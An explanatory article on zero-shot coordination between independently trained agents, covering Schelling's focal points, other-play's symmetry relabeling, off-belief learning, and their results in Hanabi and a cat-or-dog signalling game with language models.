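# Using or ignoring arbitrary labels when coordinating with unfamiliar partners

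## What does it mean to coordinate with or without labels?

In a coordination problem, people or machines do well only if their choices fit together. In the purest cases, it doesn't matter which option they choose as long as they all choose the same one. For example, drivers can all keep to the left or all keep to the right. Partners who can talk beforehand, or who share a habit, solve such problems easily. Strangers may find this harder, which matters for artificial agents because vehicles, robots and software from different makers have to work together without practising first.

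*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing or hearing each other. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are unmarked, so neither player can single one out in a way that the other could repeat. Each can do no better than pull a lever at random, so they match one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1 points.

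If one lever instead pays 0.9, it is the worst lever to match on but the only one that the strangers can tell apart from the rest. If both choose at random among the nine levers that still pay 1, they match with probability 1/9 and expect about 0.11 points. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 for certain. Mixing the two strategies does not help. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks among the nine at random, the expected payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1 and lowest, just below 0.1, when p is about 0.11.

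A pair that could practise together would settle on one of the other nine levers, since each scores more than the odd one. When Hu and colleagues trained pairs of agents to maximise their joint score, the pairs learned to earn the full point, but the same agents failed with partners from other training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a physical version of the problem, in which two robots on a collision course can each swerve left or right. Each pair that trains together settles on one side by chance, so robots from different pairs crash half the time.

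### What labels add

A label here is a name, position, colour or other mark of an option that doesn't affect the task's rules or rewards. Numbering the levers from one to ten, or painting one of them red, doesn't change the payoffs, but it gives two people something they can use to coordinate.

The classic study of how people use labels is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). He asked an informal sample of people, many of them Yale students, where and at what hour they would go to meet somebody in New York City if they had not been told where to meet, had no earlier understanding with the other person, and could not communicate. The other person faced the same problem. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

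Predicting the other person is not enough to reach such an answer, because she will go where she predicts you will go, which depends on what she thinks you predict about her, and so on. The regress stops only if something in the situation stands out to both people and each expects it to stand out to the other. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It needs to be prominent, and it helps greatly if it is unique. His respondents went to the crossroads on a map with one crossroads and many houses, and most went to the house on a map with one house and many crossroads. The 0.9 lever is also unique, but in its payoff.

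Prominence also depends on who the players are. In the interview *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling explained why Grand Central had been a popular answer. In the 1950s, most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students women's colleges, so couples met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. When he later asked students the same question, they almost never chose it. A Yale student in 1955 and a student in 2005 might well have failed to coordinate, even though each had a sensible answer.

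One can write a coordination game as a table with 1s along the diagonal, where the players match, and 0s elsewhere. Game theorists commonly required that the names of the rows and columns make no difference to the solution. Schelling rejected that requirement for these games, because players beat chance by using features that "transcend the mathematical structure of the game". He meant this as advice on correct play as well as a description of what people do, since players who follow a theory that leaves out details they could all benefit from will do worse than ordinary people do without it. In his example, one player names a card from a deck of fifty-two and a second player tries to guess it. Choosing at random is a good defence if the first player wants the guess to fail, but it throws away the only means of helping if the first player wants the guess to succeed.

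### The terms for tasks and agents

Research on cooperating agents usually describes a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Dec-POMDP specifies the agents, the possible states, each agent's possible actions, the probability of each next state, a rule for what each agent observes, and a single reward that all the agents share. Each agent acts on its own observations, which may reveal only part of the state. The lever game is about as small as a Dec-POMDP can be, with two agents, one state, one step, ten actions each, and nothing to observe.

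An agent's policy gives the probability of each possible next action, based on what the agent has observed and done so far. A joint policy π consists of one policy for each agent, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average.

Self-play means training, or testing, a team of agents that learned together, and its score is simply J(π). Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs. For two-player games, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of teams A and B as the average over the two ways of mixing them:

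XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A's first player, B's second player) + J(B's first player, A's second player)].

A large gap between self-play and cross-play shows that the agents depend on habits from their own training. In the lever game with one odd lever, teams that settle by chance on one of the nine better levers score 1 in self-play and 1/9 on average in cross-play. Teams that pull the odd lever score 0.9 in both.

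Most studies measure cross-play by pairing agents trained with the same code from different random starting points, which is an easier test than pairing agents from separate engineering teams. Wolski and colleagues measured how much easier it is for other-play, a method that trains an agent to do well with randomly relabeled partners. They trained agents with 22 variants of the code on a cooperative benchmark called Yokai and discarded the 11 variants whose agents played badly even with their own teammates. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 across variants. This result supports the usual practice, though it covers one method and one game, and a single team wrote all the variants.

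A symmetry of a task is a relabeling of states, observations and actions that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. If φ is the relabeling, s a state, a the agents' joint action and s′ the next state, then P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) must equal P(s′ | s, a), and the same must hold for rewards and observations. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a square room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the room from left to right and swapping the actions "left" and "right" leaves the task unchanged. With ten levers that have equal payoffs, all 10! = 3,628,800 ways of reshuffling the lever names are symmetries, provided that the same reshuffling applies to both players. Lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9 leaves 9! = 362,880 symmetries, all of which keep that lever's name fixed.

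An agent breaks symmetry when it treats two options differently even though a symmetry maps one onto the other. For example, it might always pull the third of nine equal levers. A policy is symmetry-equivariant if no symmetry changes it. In the lever game, such a policy must give the nine equal levers the same probability, so the earlier calculation with p covers every symmetry-equivariant policy, as long as both players use the same one.

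These definitions separate differences in a task's structure from differences in its labels. Treutlein and colleagues call structural information endogenous, because it lies in the task's dynamics and rewards, and label information exogenous, because it comes from outside them. The 0.9 payoff is endogenous, while red paint on a lever and the fame of Grand Central are exogenous.

A task's labels and its structure can make different options stand out. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, built a selection game in which one option stands out through its description and another through the structure of the Dec-POMDP. They asked several language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write policies for the game as code. Either focal point would have worked if all the policies had used it, but they did not choose consistently between the two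 and scored worse in cross-play than in self-play.

### Hanabi

Much of the evidence on coordination with strangers comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for artificial agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own.

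On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. This costs one of the group's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, which recovers a token, and draws a new one.
- **Play.** The player tries to add a card to its stack. If the card is not the next one needed, the group loses one of its three lives.

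Each card on a stack is worth one point, up to a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a group that loses its third life scores zero, but many studies let the group keep its points. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these methods strict and partial scoring. A group that places 15 cards and then loses its last life scores 0 under strict scoring and 15 under partial scoring, so results from studies that use different methods are not directly comparable.

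The colours in Hanabi are arbitrary labels, because swapping red with blue throughout leaves the game unchanged. The five colours can be relabeled in 5! = 120 ways. The ranks are not arbitrary, because swapping 1s with 5s would change which cards can start a stack and how many copies of each card exist.

In the card game Hanabi, hints are too scarce to identify every card that the group needs, so players read more into a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a partner's hint that a card is green. The card's colour is grounded information, meaning that it follows from the rules alone, regardless of who gave the hint or why. If the two players have agreed to reveal a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card". That second meaning depends on a convention, a regularity in behaviour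 that helps partners only because they share it.

Agents that train together readily form conventions of this sort. Hu and colleagues (2020) examined an agent that hinted a particular colour to get its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand. An agent from a separate training run read the same hint as a signal to play its second card.

People also infer more from a hint than its literal content. In 425 recorded games from an online Hanabi site, Fukushima and colleagues found that human plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than expected from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Players on that site have a published set of conventions, and casual players may rely on conventions less. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of conventions, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards would also produce such a gap.

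### The assumption of no shared labels

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating at a first meeting with a partner that was trained independently for the same purpose. Hu and colleagues (2020) framed it as a design problem in which several firms build agents, such as self-driving cars, that will meet in situations nobody can list in advance. The firms can agree beforehand on a training method, but they cannot train their agents together or agree on what the agents will do in a particular task. The problem is to choose a method that will let the agents cooperate when they meet.

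The paper also makes the strong assumption that the designers share no labels for states, actions or observations. Treutlein and colleagues later made this assumption precise by giving each designer a separate copy of the task with random numbering. One designer's lever 3 may be another's lever 8, so the instruction "pull lever 3" is useless, but "pull the lever whose payoff differs from the others" works in every copy.

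The related field of ad hoc teamwork drops the requirement that partners be trained for the same purpose. The best choice in the lever game then depends on how the partner was trained. An agent should expect partners trained by self-play to pull one of the nine better levers, so it does best to choose among those nine at random, for an expected payoff of 1/9. The odd lever would earn nothing with these partners, but it earns 0.9 with a partner trained for zero-shot coordination.

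If partners share no labels, agents lose nothing by ignoring them. Hu and colleagues (2020) describe their setting as a special case of Schelling's, one without the shared context from which focal points usually come. Schelling's objection applies when agents built for that special case meet partners who share labels with them. The objection is strongest when the structure of a task singles out no option. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Training can remove habits such as "always pick green", but it does not give the agents another way to settle on the same card. If they also cannot signal during play, they match one time in five.

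Real strangers fit the assumption to varying degrees. Two programs may number the same actions differently, which makes a shared rule about numbers useless, whereas two people looking at the same levers see the same red paint. Language models receive their tasks as text, so every option comes with a name, but two models can interpret the same name differently. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a game in which one player can use a light to signal whether an animal is a cat or a dog. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Renaming the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light" changed how often several models signalled, although the payoffs were identical.

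It is therefore an open question whether agents must ignore labels to work with strangers. That requirement may follow only from the assumption that strangers share no labels.

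## How does other-play train agents to ignore arbitrary labels?

Self-play rewards a team for any shared habit that works, even one that depends only on a label. In other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agent still trains with its own team, but the training program keeps shuffling the labels between teammates. Habits that depend on particular labels then stop working, so they are no longer rewarded.

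### How a symmetry changes a policy

The symmetries of a task form a set, written Φ. Besides preserving the transition probabilities, each one-to-one relabeling φ in the set must satisfy two conditions for all states s and s′, joint actions a, observations o and agents i:

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

R is the reward, and O is the probability that agent i observes o. Φ always contains the trivial relabeling that changes nothing.

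A symmetry also turns one policy into another. Let τ be an agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let φ(τ) be the same history with every item relabeled. The relabeled policy φ(π) then satisfies

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

φ(π) takes the relabeled action after the relabeled history with the same probability that π takes the original action after the original history. For example, if π always pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 8, then φ(π) always pulls lever 8. If a Hanabi policy hints red to ask for a discard and φ swaps red with blue, the relabeled policy hints blue to ask for a discard.

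This definition applies only when the players have the same possible actions and observations, and it excludes symmetries that swap the players themselves. Treutlein and colleagues later extended it to remove both restrictions.

### The two objectives

For two players with policies π₁ and π₂, self-play looks for the pair that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

J_OP(π) = the average, over all φ in Φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

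with equal weight on every symmetry. Player 1 therefore prepares for a partner who follows player 2's strategy but may have broken the task's symmetries in any of the possible ways.

In the lever game with the 0.9 lever, self-play and other-play rank the options in opposite orders. If both players always pull lever 3, which pays 1, their self-play score is 1. Under other-play, the symmetries move the partner's choice to each of the nine equal levers equally often, so the players match one time in nine and score 1/9 on average. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a team that pulls it scores 0.9 under both objectives.

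| What both players do | Self-play score | Other-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the same 1-point lever | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Pick among the nine 1-point levers at random | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If each player on a team pulls the odd lever with probability p, the team's other-play score is given by the earlier formula for mixed strategies, 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, even if the players favour one of the nine equal levers. Favouring one therefore doesn't raise the score, and always pulling the odd lever remains the best choice. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in 30 training runs per method. The other-play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

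In some tasks, players who mismatch lose points instead of just failing to gain them. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) describe such a game in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Each player chooses A, B or C. The players gain 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they gain 1. The only nontrivial symmetry swaps A and B. A team that always chooses A scores 2 in self-play, but its other-play score is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. A team that always chooses C scores 1 on both measures, so other-play selects C.

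C happens to be safe, since it pays 1 whatever the partner does, but the 0.9 lever pays nothing unless the partner pulls it too. Other-play selects the 0.9 lever only because a partner trained in the same way will also choose it.

### Why relabeling one player is enough

The objective relabels only the partner, but when two independently trained agents meet, each has made its own arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected score is the same in both situations, that is, J_OP(π) = J(π_Φ). Here π_Φ is the joint policy in which each player independently draws a random symmetry before the episode and then plays its own policy relabeled by that symmetry.

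The proof uses two facts. Relabeling both players' policies with the same symmetry leaves the score unchanged, because the whole task looks the same after relabeling. And if one takes every symmetry in Φ and follows each with the same further symmetry, the results are again all the members of Φ, each appearing once. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By definition, J_OP(π) is the average of J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) over all φ₂.
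2. Relabeling both players by another random symmetry φ₁ changes nothing, so this equals the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))) over all φ₁ and φ₂.
3. For any given φ₁, the combination "φ₂, then φ₁" is equally likely to be any member of Φ. A single random symmetry can therefore replace it, which gives the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)).
4. The two players now have independent random relabelings, so this average is J(π_Φ).

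In the lever game, one player in step 1 pulls lever 3 and the other pulls one of the nine at random. In step 4, each player pulls one of the nine at random. In both cases, they match one time in nine.

Step 3 works only if Φ is a mathematical group, meaning that combining or reversing its symmetries always gives a symmetry that is also in Φ. Suppose a designer with three equal levers lists only "change nothing", "swap 1 and 2" and "swap 2 and 3". A player who always pulls lever 1 then matches a relabeled copy of itself with probability 2/3. Two independently relabeled copies match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so the equality fails. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) use a related method that averages a network's outputs over relabelings, and this method also requires the relabelings to form a group.

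The result also shows that other-play doesn't forbid symmetry breaking. With ten identical levers, a player who always pulls lever 3 has an other-play score of 0.1, and so does a player who chooses at random. The objective removes the benefit of favouring one lever, but a trained agent may still do so.

### The claim that other-play is the best learning rule

Hu and colleagues then considered the designers who produce policies. They define a learning rule as a procedure that takes a description of a task and returns a policy. Two designers are in a "meta-equilibrium" if neither could expect a higher score by changing learning rules while the other keeps theirs. The paper's main theoretical claim is that other-play is a best response to a partner who uses other-play, and that no meta-equilibrium gives a higher score than the one in which both use it.

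The argument assumes that the designers share no labels. Hu and colleagues reason that if the task comes without labels, a learning rule must be equally likely to return a policy π and any relabeled version φ(π). A designer's rule may return "pull lever 3", but which physical lever has that number is random. So whatever rule the designers choose, they play a uniform mixture of relabeled policies. By the result above, the other-play objective measures how well such a mixture does, so the rule that maximises it should be the best available.

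This step fails when designers share labels. Two designers whose levers have the same numbers could both adopt the rule "pull the lowest-numbered lever among those worth the most points". They would earn 1 point instead of 0.9, and neither could gain by switching, so the claim gives designers no reason to ignore labels that they know their partners can see. Treutlein and colleagues later found that the proof also assumes a single best policy, which some tasks don't have.

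### How the training works

Hu and colleagues train agents on this objective by changing what the agents see, without changing the learning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry independently for each player, who sees the task relabeled by that symmetry until the episode ends. When a player acts, the program translates the action into the task's real labels, computes the result, and shows it to each player in that player's labels. Both players receive the usual shared reward, so any self-play algorithm can train them.

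In Hanabi, for example, player 1 might see the blue cards as red while player 2 sees them as green. When player 1 hints "red", the game records a hint about blue cards, and player 2 learns that some of its cards are "green". Player 2 also sees the blue stack as green, so it can still work out which stack those cards belong to. But a private code in which "red" means "discard your first card" fails, because over many episodes player 2 sees that hint as each of the five colours equally often and can't tell it from any other colour hint.

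The two relabelings have to be independent. If both players saw blue as red, their private code would still work. In ordinary domain randomisation, developers vary irrelevant features of the training data, such as the camera angle in photographs, so that a model learns to ignore them. Other-play differs by giving teammates different variations at the same time.

### The 2020 Hanabi experiment

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on two-player Hanabi, where they permuted only the card colours. They added it to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) had introduced SAD for self-play. A learning agent must sometimes act at random to discover better strategies, but random actions make it harder for a partner to infer anything from its behaviour. During training, SAD therefore shows the partner both the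 action the agent took and the action it currently rates best. After training, the agent stops acting at random, so the two actions are the same and the partner needs no extra information.

Hu and colleagues also trained some of the agents on an auxiliary task made for Hanabi, which was to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or unknown. They compared four methods: training with and without other-play, each with and without this task. For each method, they trained 12 models, using four network designs and three random starting points per design. They then paired every model with every other model from the same method for 10,000 games per pairing.

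| Method | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points without the auxiliary task and by more than 4 with it. Self-play scores hardly changed, because the agents found other strategies that worked about as well with their own teammates. In the lever game, however, giving up arbitrary conventions lowered the self-play score from 1 to 0.9.

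Most of the improvement in average score came from losing fewer games outright. Muglich and colleagues (2022) score a game as zero if the team loses all its lives. They found that this happened in 87.2% of games played by pairs of the original SAD agents, compared with 30.8% for pairs trained with other-play. Together with the average scores, these rates imply that SAD pairs scored about 20 points in each game they survived, and other-play pairs about 22.

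The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone did, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to rely on grounded information and confident predictions. If so, colour codes were only part of what made the SAD agents incompatible. However, the auxiliary task was specific to Hanabi, while other-play can apply to any problem with known symmetries.

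The benefit also varied with network size. Under other-play without the auxiliary task, models with the simplest network coordinated almost perfectly with one another. Larger networks developed more varied strategies and scored lower in cross-play. The 132 pairings per method, counting both seating orders, come from only 12 models, so one bad model affects a sixth of them. Wolski and colleagues point out that pairings which share a model are not independent, so the usual margins of error are invalid. The difference between 2.52 and 15.32 is too large for this dependence to explain, but the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

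The size of the gain also depends on the base method. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) added other-play with all 120 colour symmetries to a different learning algorithm, which raised the cross-play score only from 4.02 to 8.61. The 2020 scores are no longer the best, as Forkel and colleagues have reached 24.45 in two-player cross-play without supplying any symmetries.

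Hu and colleagues recorded which actions followed which hints over 1,000 self-play games per agent. Codes that gave one colour a private meaning were common among the SAD agents but disappeared under other-play. The best other-play agent without the auxiliary task mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down a card's identity in combination with a later rank hint. Experienced human players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found the strategy easy to follow.

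Another of their experiments shows why it helps to look at behaviour as well as scores. They trained two separate populations of four agents, pairing agents at random within each. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own population and about 20 with agents from the other. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, and both broke the colour symmetry, so their agents scored well together only because they seldom hinted colours.

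### What other-play leaves in place

Other-play needs someone to supply the symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, where the rules treat all colours alike, but harder in tasks with less obvious structure. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding a task's symmetries is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks of nodes and links are identical apart from the names of the nodes.

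If the list of symmetries is incomplete, agents can keep some arbitrary habits. Suppose the designers of the lever game list only the reshufflings of levers 1 to 5, overlooking that levers 6 to 9 also pay 1 point. A team that always pulls lever 7 then gets a perfect score in training, because no listed symmetry moves that lever. If separate training runs each settle on one of the four overlooked levers at random, agents from different runs match only a quarter of the time.

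Adding relabelings that are not symmetries causes the opposite problem. Muglich and colleagues (2025) explain that a method that treated every policy as a relabeling of every other would train agents to play with a random partner. They also describe a two-step game in which two ways of matching earn the same total reward but lead through different states. Swapping them is not a symmetry, so other-play does not stop different teams from settling on different ways of matching.

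Even with a complete list of symmetries, agents may not learn to treat symmetric situations alike. Muglich and colleagues (2022) tested this on the 12 SAD models trained with other-play. They fed each network ten recoloured versions of its observations, translated the outputs back into the original colours, and averaged them. This raised the average cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48. It would have had no effect on a network that already treated the colours alike, so the models had evidently kept some colour preferences despite training on all 120 permutations.

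Other conventions survive because they break no symmetry. In the 2020 experiment, the worst partner for the best SAD agent with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Reshuffling the colours turns one colour hint into another, but they all mean the same thing, so the convention works perfectly in training. A partner from another run that takes the hint literally, or that has learned that colour hints mean "keep this card", will misunderstand it.

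Ranks leave even more room for such conventions, since no symmetry of Hanabi swaps a 1 with a 2, and agents can give each rank hint its own meaning. When Hu and colleagues (2021) retrained other-play agents with the auxiliary task on a newer network, the agents in every run learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card, and they averaged 21.77 points with one another. Hu and colleagues also trained an agent to signal plays with colour hints, by giving it a bonus for hinting colours early in training. The rank-hinting agents averaged 4.05 points with this partner. Neither convention needs to favour one colour over another, so shuffling the colours cannot remove either.

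## How does off-belief learning avoid arbitrary conventions?

Other-play cannot remove conventions that break no symmetry, and many tasks have few symmetries or none. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the inference that conventions depend on. For example, a hint can mean "play this card" only if the receiver infers something from the partner's choice to give it. Agents trained with off-belief learning make no such inferences, or only those that follow from a policy fixed in advance. The method also doesn't require designers to list a task's symmetries.

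### Reading past actions through a base policy

A Hanabi player cannot see her own cards, so she must estimate them from her partner's past actions and also predict what her partner will do next. Agents in self-play use their team's own policy for both. Off-belief learning uses a fixed base policy, π₀, to interpret past actions and the policy being learned, π₁, to predict future ones.

Let τ again be one agent's history, including the partner's actions that it saw. Let h be the full history of the game, including the parts that the agent could not see. The off-belief operator turns π₀ into π₁ in three steps:

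1. The agent works out how likely each full history is, given what it has seen and assuming that π₀ chose every past action: B(h | τ) = P(h | τ, π₀).
2. It then works out the value of each action a. This is the reward it would get now plus the later reward if everyone followed π₁ from then on, averaged over the possible histories: Q(a | τ) = Σ B(h | τ) [R(s, a) + V(h, a)]. The sum runs over h, s is the current state in h, and V is the expected later reward.
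3. It chooses actions with higher values more often: π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T), where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number T, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

In step 2, the partners who follow π₁ will also interpret the agent's next action, like all earlier ones, as if π₀ had chosen it. They won't decode a secret code, so using one is worthless, although an action that shows a partner something is still useful.

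For example, a player may be told that a card is green when a green card in that position is equally likely to be playable or not. A partner who acts at random gives this hint equally often in both cases, so the player learns only the colour, and the odds that the card is playable stay even.

The same reasoning works in general. Bayes' rule weights each possible history by the probability that π₀ would have taken the partner's actions in it. If π₀ ignores private information, that probability is the same for every history that fits what the agent saw, so it cancels. What remains is the grounded belief,

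B_G(h | τ) = P(h) ∏ P(oₜ | h) / Σ P(h′) ∏ P(oₜ | h′),

where oₜ is the agent's observation at step t, the products run over all steps so far, and the sum runs over all histories h′. Hu and colleagues proved that any such base policy leads, as T approaches zero, to an optimal grounded policy. This is the best way to play for agents who rely only on grounded information and expect their partners to do the same.

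In Hanabi, the cancellation is almost exact. Fukushima and colleagues note that with a random base policy, past actions carry almost no information beyond their literal content. The little that remains probably arises because the rules forbid hints about a colour or rank that the partner doesn't hold. When the partner's hand has few colours, a random player has fewer legal moves and so makes each one slightly more often.

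Hu and colleagues point out that the simpler approach of giving ordinary self-play agents the grounded belief as an extra input would fail, because the agents would still develop conventions and the input would lose its meaning.

### Why independent runs should agree

The central theorem is that the operator produces exactly one policy π₁ for each base policy and each T above zero, provided the game has a bounded length and only one player acts at a time.

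The proof works backwards from the end of the game, when no rewards remain. At the last decision, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on beliefs derived from π₀. Both are fixed, so step 3 gives a single answer. Each earlier decision depends on the same fixed quantities and on later choices that are already determined. The argument isn't circular because histories only get longer.

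In self-play, the best response to a hint depends on when partners give it, and the best time to give it depends on how partners respond. Any self-consistent code works, and different training runs produce different ones. Off-belief learning avoids this circularity because the response depends on when the fixed policy π₀ would give the hint.

The temperature has to be positive because of ties. The formula gives equally good actions equal probability, whereas an agent that always took the best action would have to break ties, and another agent might break them differently. Uniqueness also keeps π₁ from depending on arbitrary labels when π₀ is uniformly random. Relabeling the task by a symmetry then changes neither the task nor π₀, so it can't change π₁ either.

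Two designers who compute π₁ separately will therefore do as well together as if they had computed it jointly, provided that they use the same π₀ and T. The theorem doesn't say how well that is. A second result gives a lower bound,

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max T/e,

where t_max is the maximum number of steps and e is about 2.718. Choosing by the formula in step 3 costs at most T/e per step compared with always taking the best action. When T is small, π₁ therefore scores at least about as well as π₀, but this guarantees little if π₀ is random.

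### The cat-or-dog game

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on a small game, which Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides it from Bob. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can quit for 0.5 points or name the pet. The team gains 10 points if he names it correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't.

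Self-play agents learned to signal with the light, but "on" meant cat in some runs and dog in others. Pairs from different runs therefore scored +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, for an average of about zero.

With a random base policy, Bob learns nothing from the light. Guessing the pet scores ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes it, Bob names the pet he sees, and they score 5 whether or not they trained together.

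Removing the barrier is a good choice only if Alice can count on Bob to use what he sees. Off-belief learning lets her do so because it assumes Bob acted at random only in the past. In a cognitive hierarchy, an older game-theory model in which each level responds as well as it can to players at lower levels, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random in the future too. If Bob picks one of his three options at random, his move is worth about 0.17 on average, so removing the barrier would lose almost 5 points, and she ends the game for 1 point instead. At level 2, she would still end the game if she thought Bob equally likely to be random or level 1, since removing the barrier would then be worth only about 0.08. In the experiment, the hierarchy never produced the barrier solution, and it led to incompatible light codes at higher levels.

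Other-play would also solve this game, because a light code breaks the symmetry between cats and dogs. Other-play loses that advantage if 51% of the pets are cats and switching on the light lowers the score by 0.01 points. No relabeling then leaves the task unchanged, so other-play is the same as self-play. The two codes differ in value by only 0.0002 points, and training could easily settle on either. Off-belief agents would still remove the barrier, because guessing "cat" without seeing the pet is worth only 0.2 points to Bob.

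Language models often miss the safe solution. In tests by Hayler and colleagues, pairs of different models scored well below 5 on the original game. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then always switched the light on, whichever pet it saw. The much smaller Qwen3-14B removed the barrier in over 95% of cases under the standard prompt. The models consistently removed the barrier when the researchers instructed them to avoid arbitrary conventions.

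### How conventions return level by level

Players who draw no conclusions from their partners' choices waste information. Off-belief learning can recover some of it when it is applied repeatedly. The policy learned from a random base policy is called level 1. Level 2 uses level 1 as its base policy, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent therefore expects its partner to have acted sensibly. If the partner passed up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner probably knew a reason not to make it.

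The cat-or-dog game shows how a convention can arise in this way. Suppose that 60% of the pets are cats and there is again no penalty for using the light. At level 1, a Bob who can't see the pet guesses "cat", which earns an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. Alice therefore leaves the barrier in place for a cat and removes it for a dog, and they average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. A level-2 Bob assumes that Alice is playing at level 1, so when she leaves the barrier in place, he concludes that the pet is certainly a cat. This convention follows from the payoffs and the share of cats, so independent runs should all arrive at it.

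In Hanabi, conventions came from the order of hints. Hu and colleagues found that when level-1 agents wanted a partner to play a card, they sometimes hinted its colour first and sometimes its rank. The agents chose whichever hint gave the partner a better chance of having a playable card, judging only from public information. Level-2 agents could then infer something from that choice, and later levels developed more elaborate conventions from it.

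If repeating the operator eventually stops changing the policy, no player can gain more than t_max T/e by deviating from that policy at any point in the game. This bound doesn't hold for the intermediate levels. A player who knew that their partner was a level-1 agent could often do better by inferring more from the partner's hints.

Small training errors can also grow from level to level. In the cat-or-dog game, the higher-level agents from different runs began to diverge, although the theorem implies they should be identical. A level-1 Alice almost never uses the light, so a level-2 Bob has very little evidence about what it means. If by chance she used it slightly more often for cats in one run, he may learn that light means cat, which brings back an arbitrary code. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation to fix this.

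### Results in Hanabi

Hanabi has too many histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on games played by the base policy to guess a player's hidden cards. During training, the program samples a hand from this network, places it in a copy of the game, and simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply. The agent learns from the rewards in the copy. The trained agents always take the action they rate highest, which corresponds to T = 0, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

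The network also has to interpret games unlike those it learned from, because better players reach positions that weaker ones rarely see. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues deliberately made this problem worse by using a version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three. In their hardest condition, the network guessed a hand compatible with the known facts only about 83% of the time. Training it partly on positions from the next level's games raised this to over 99.5%.

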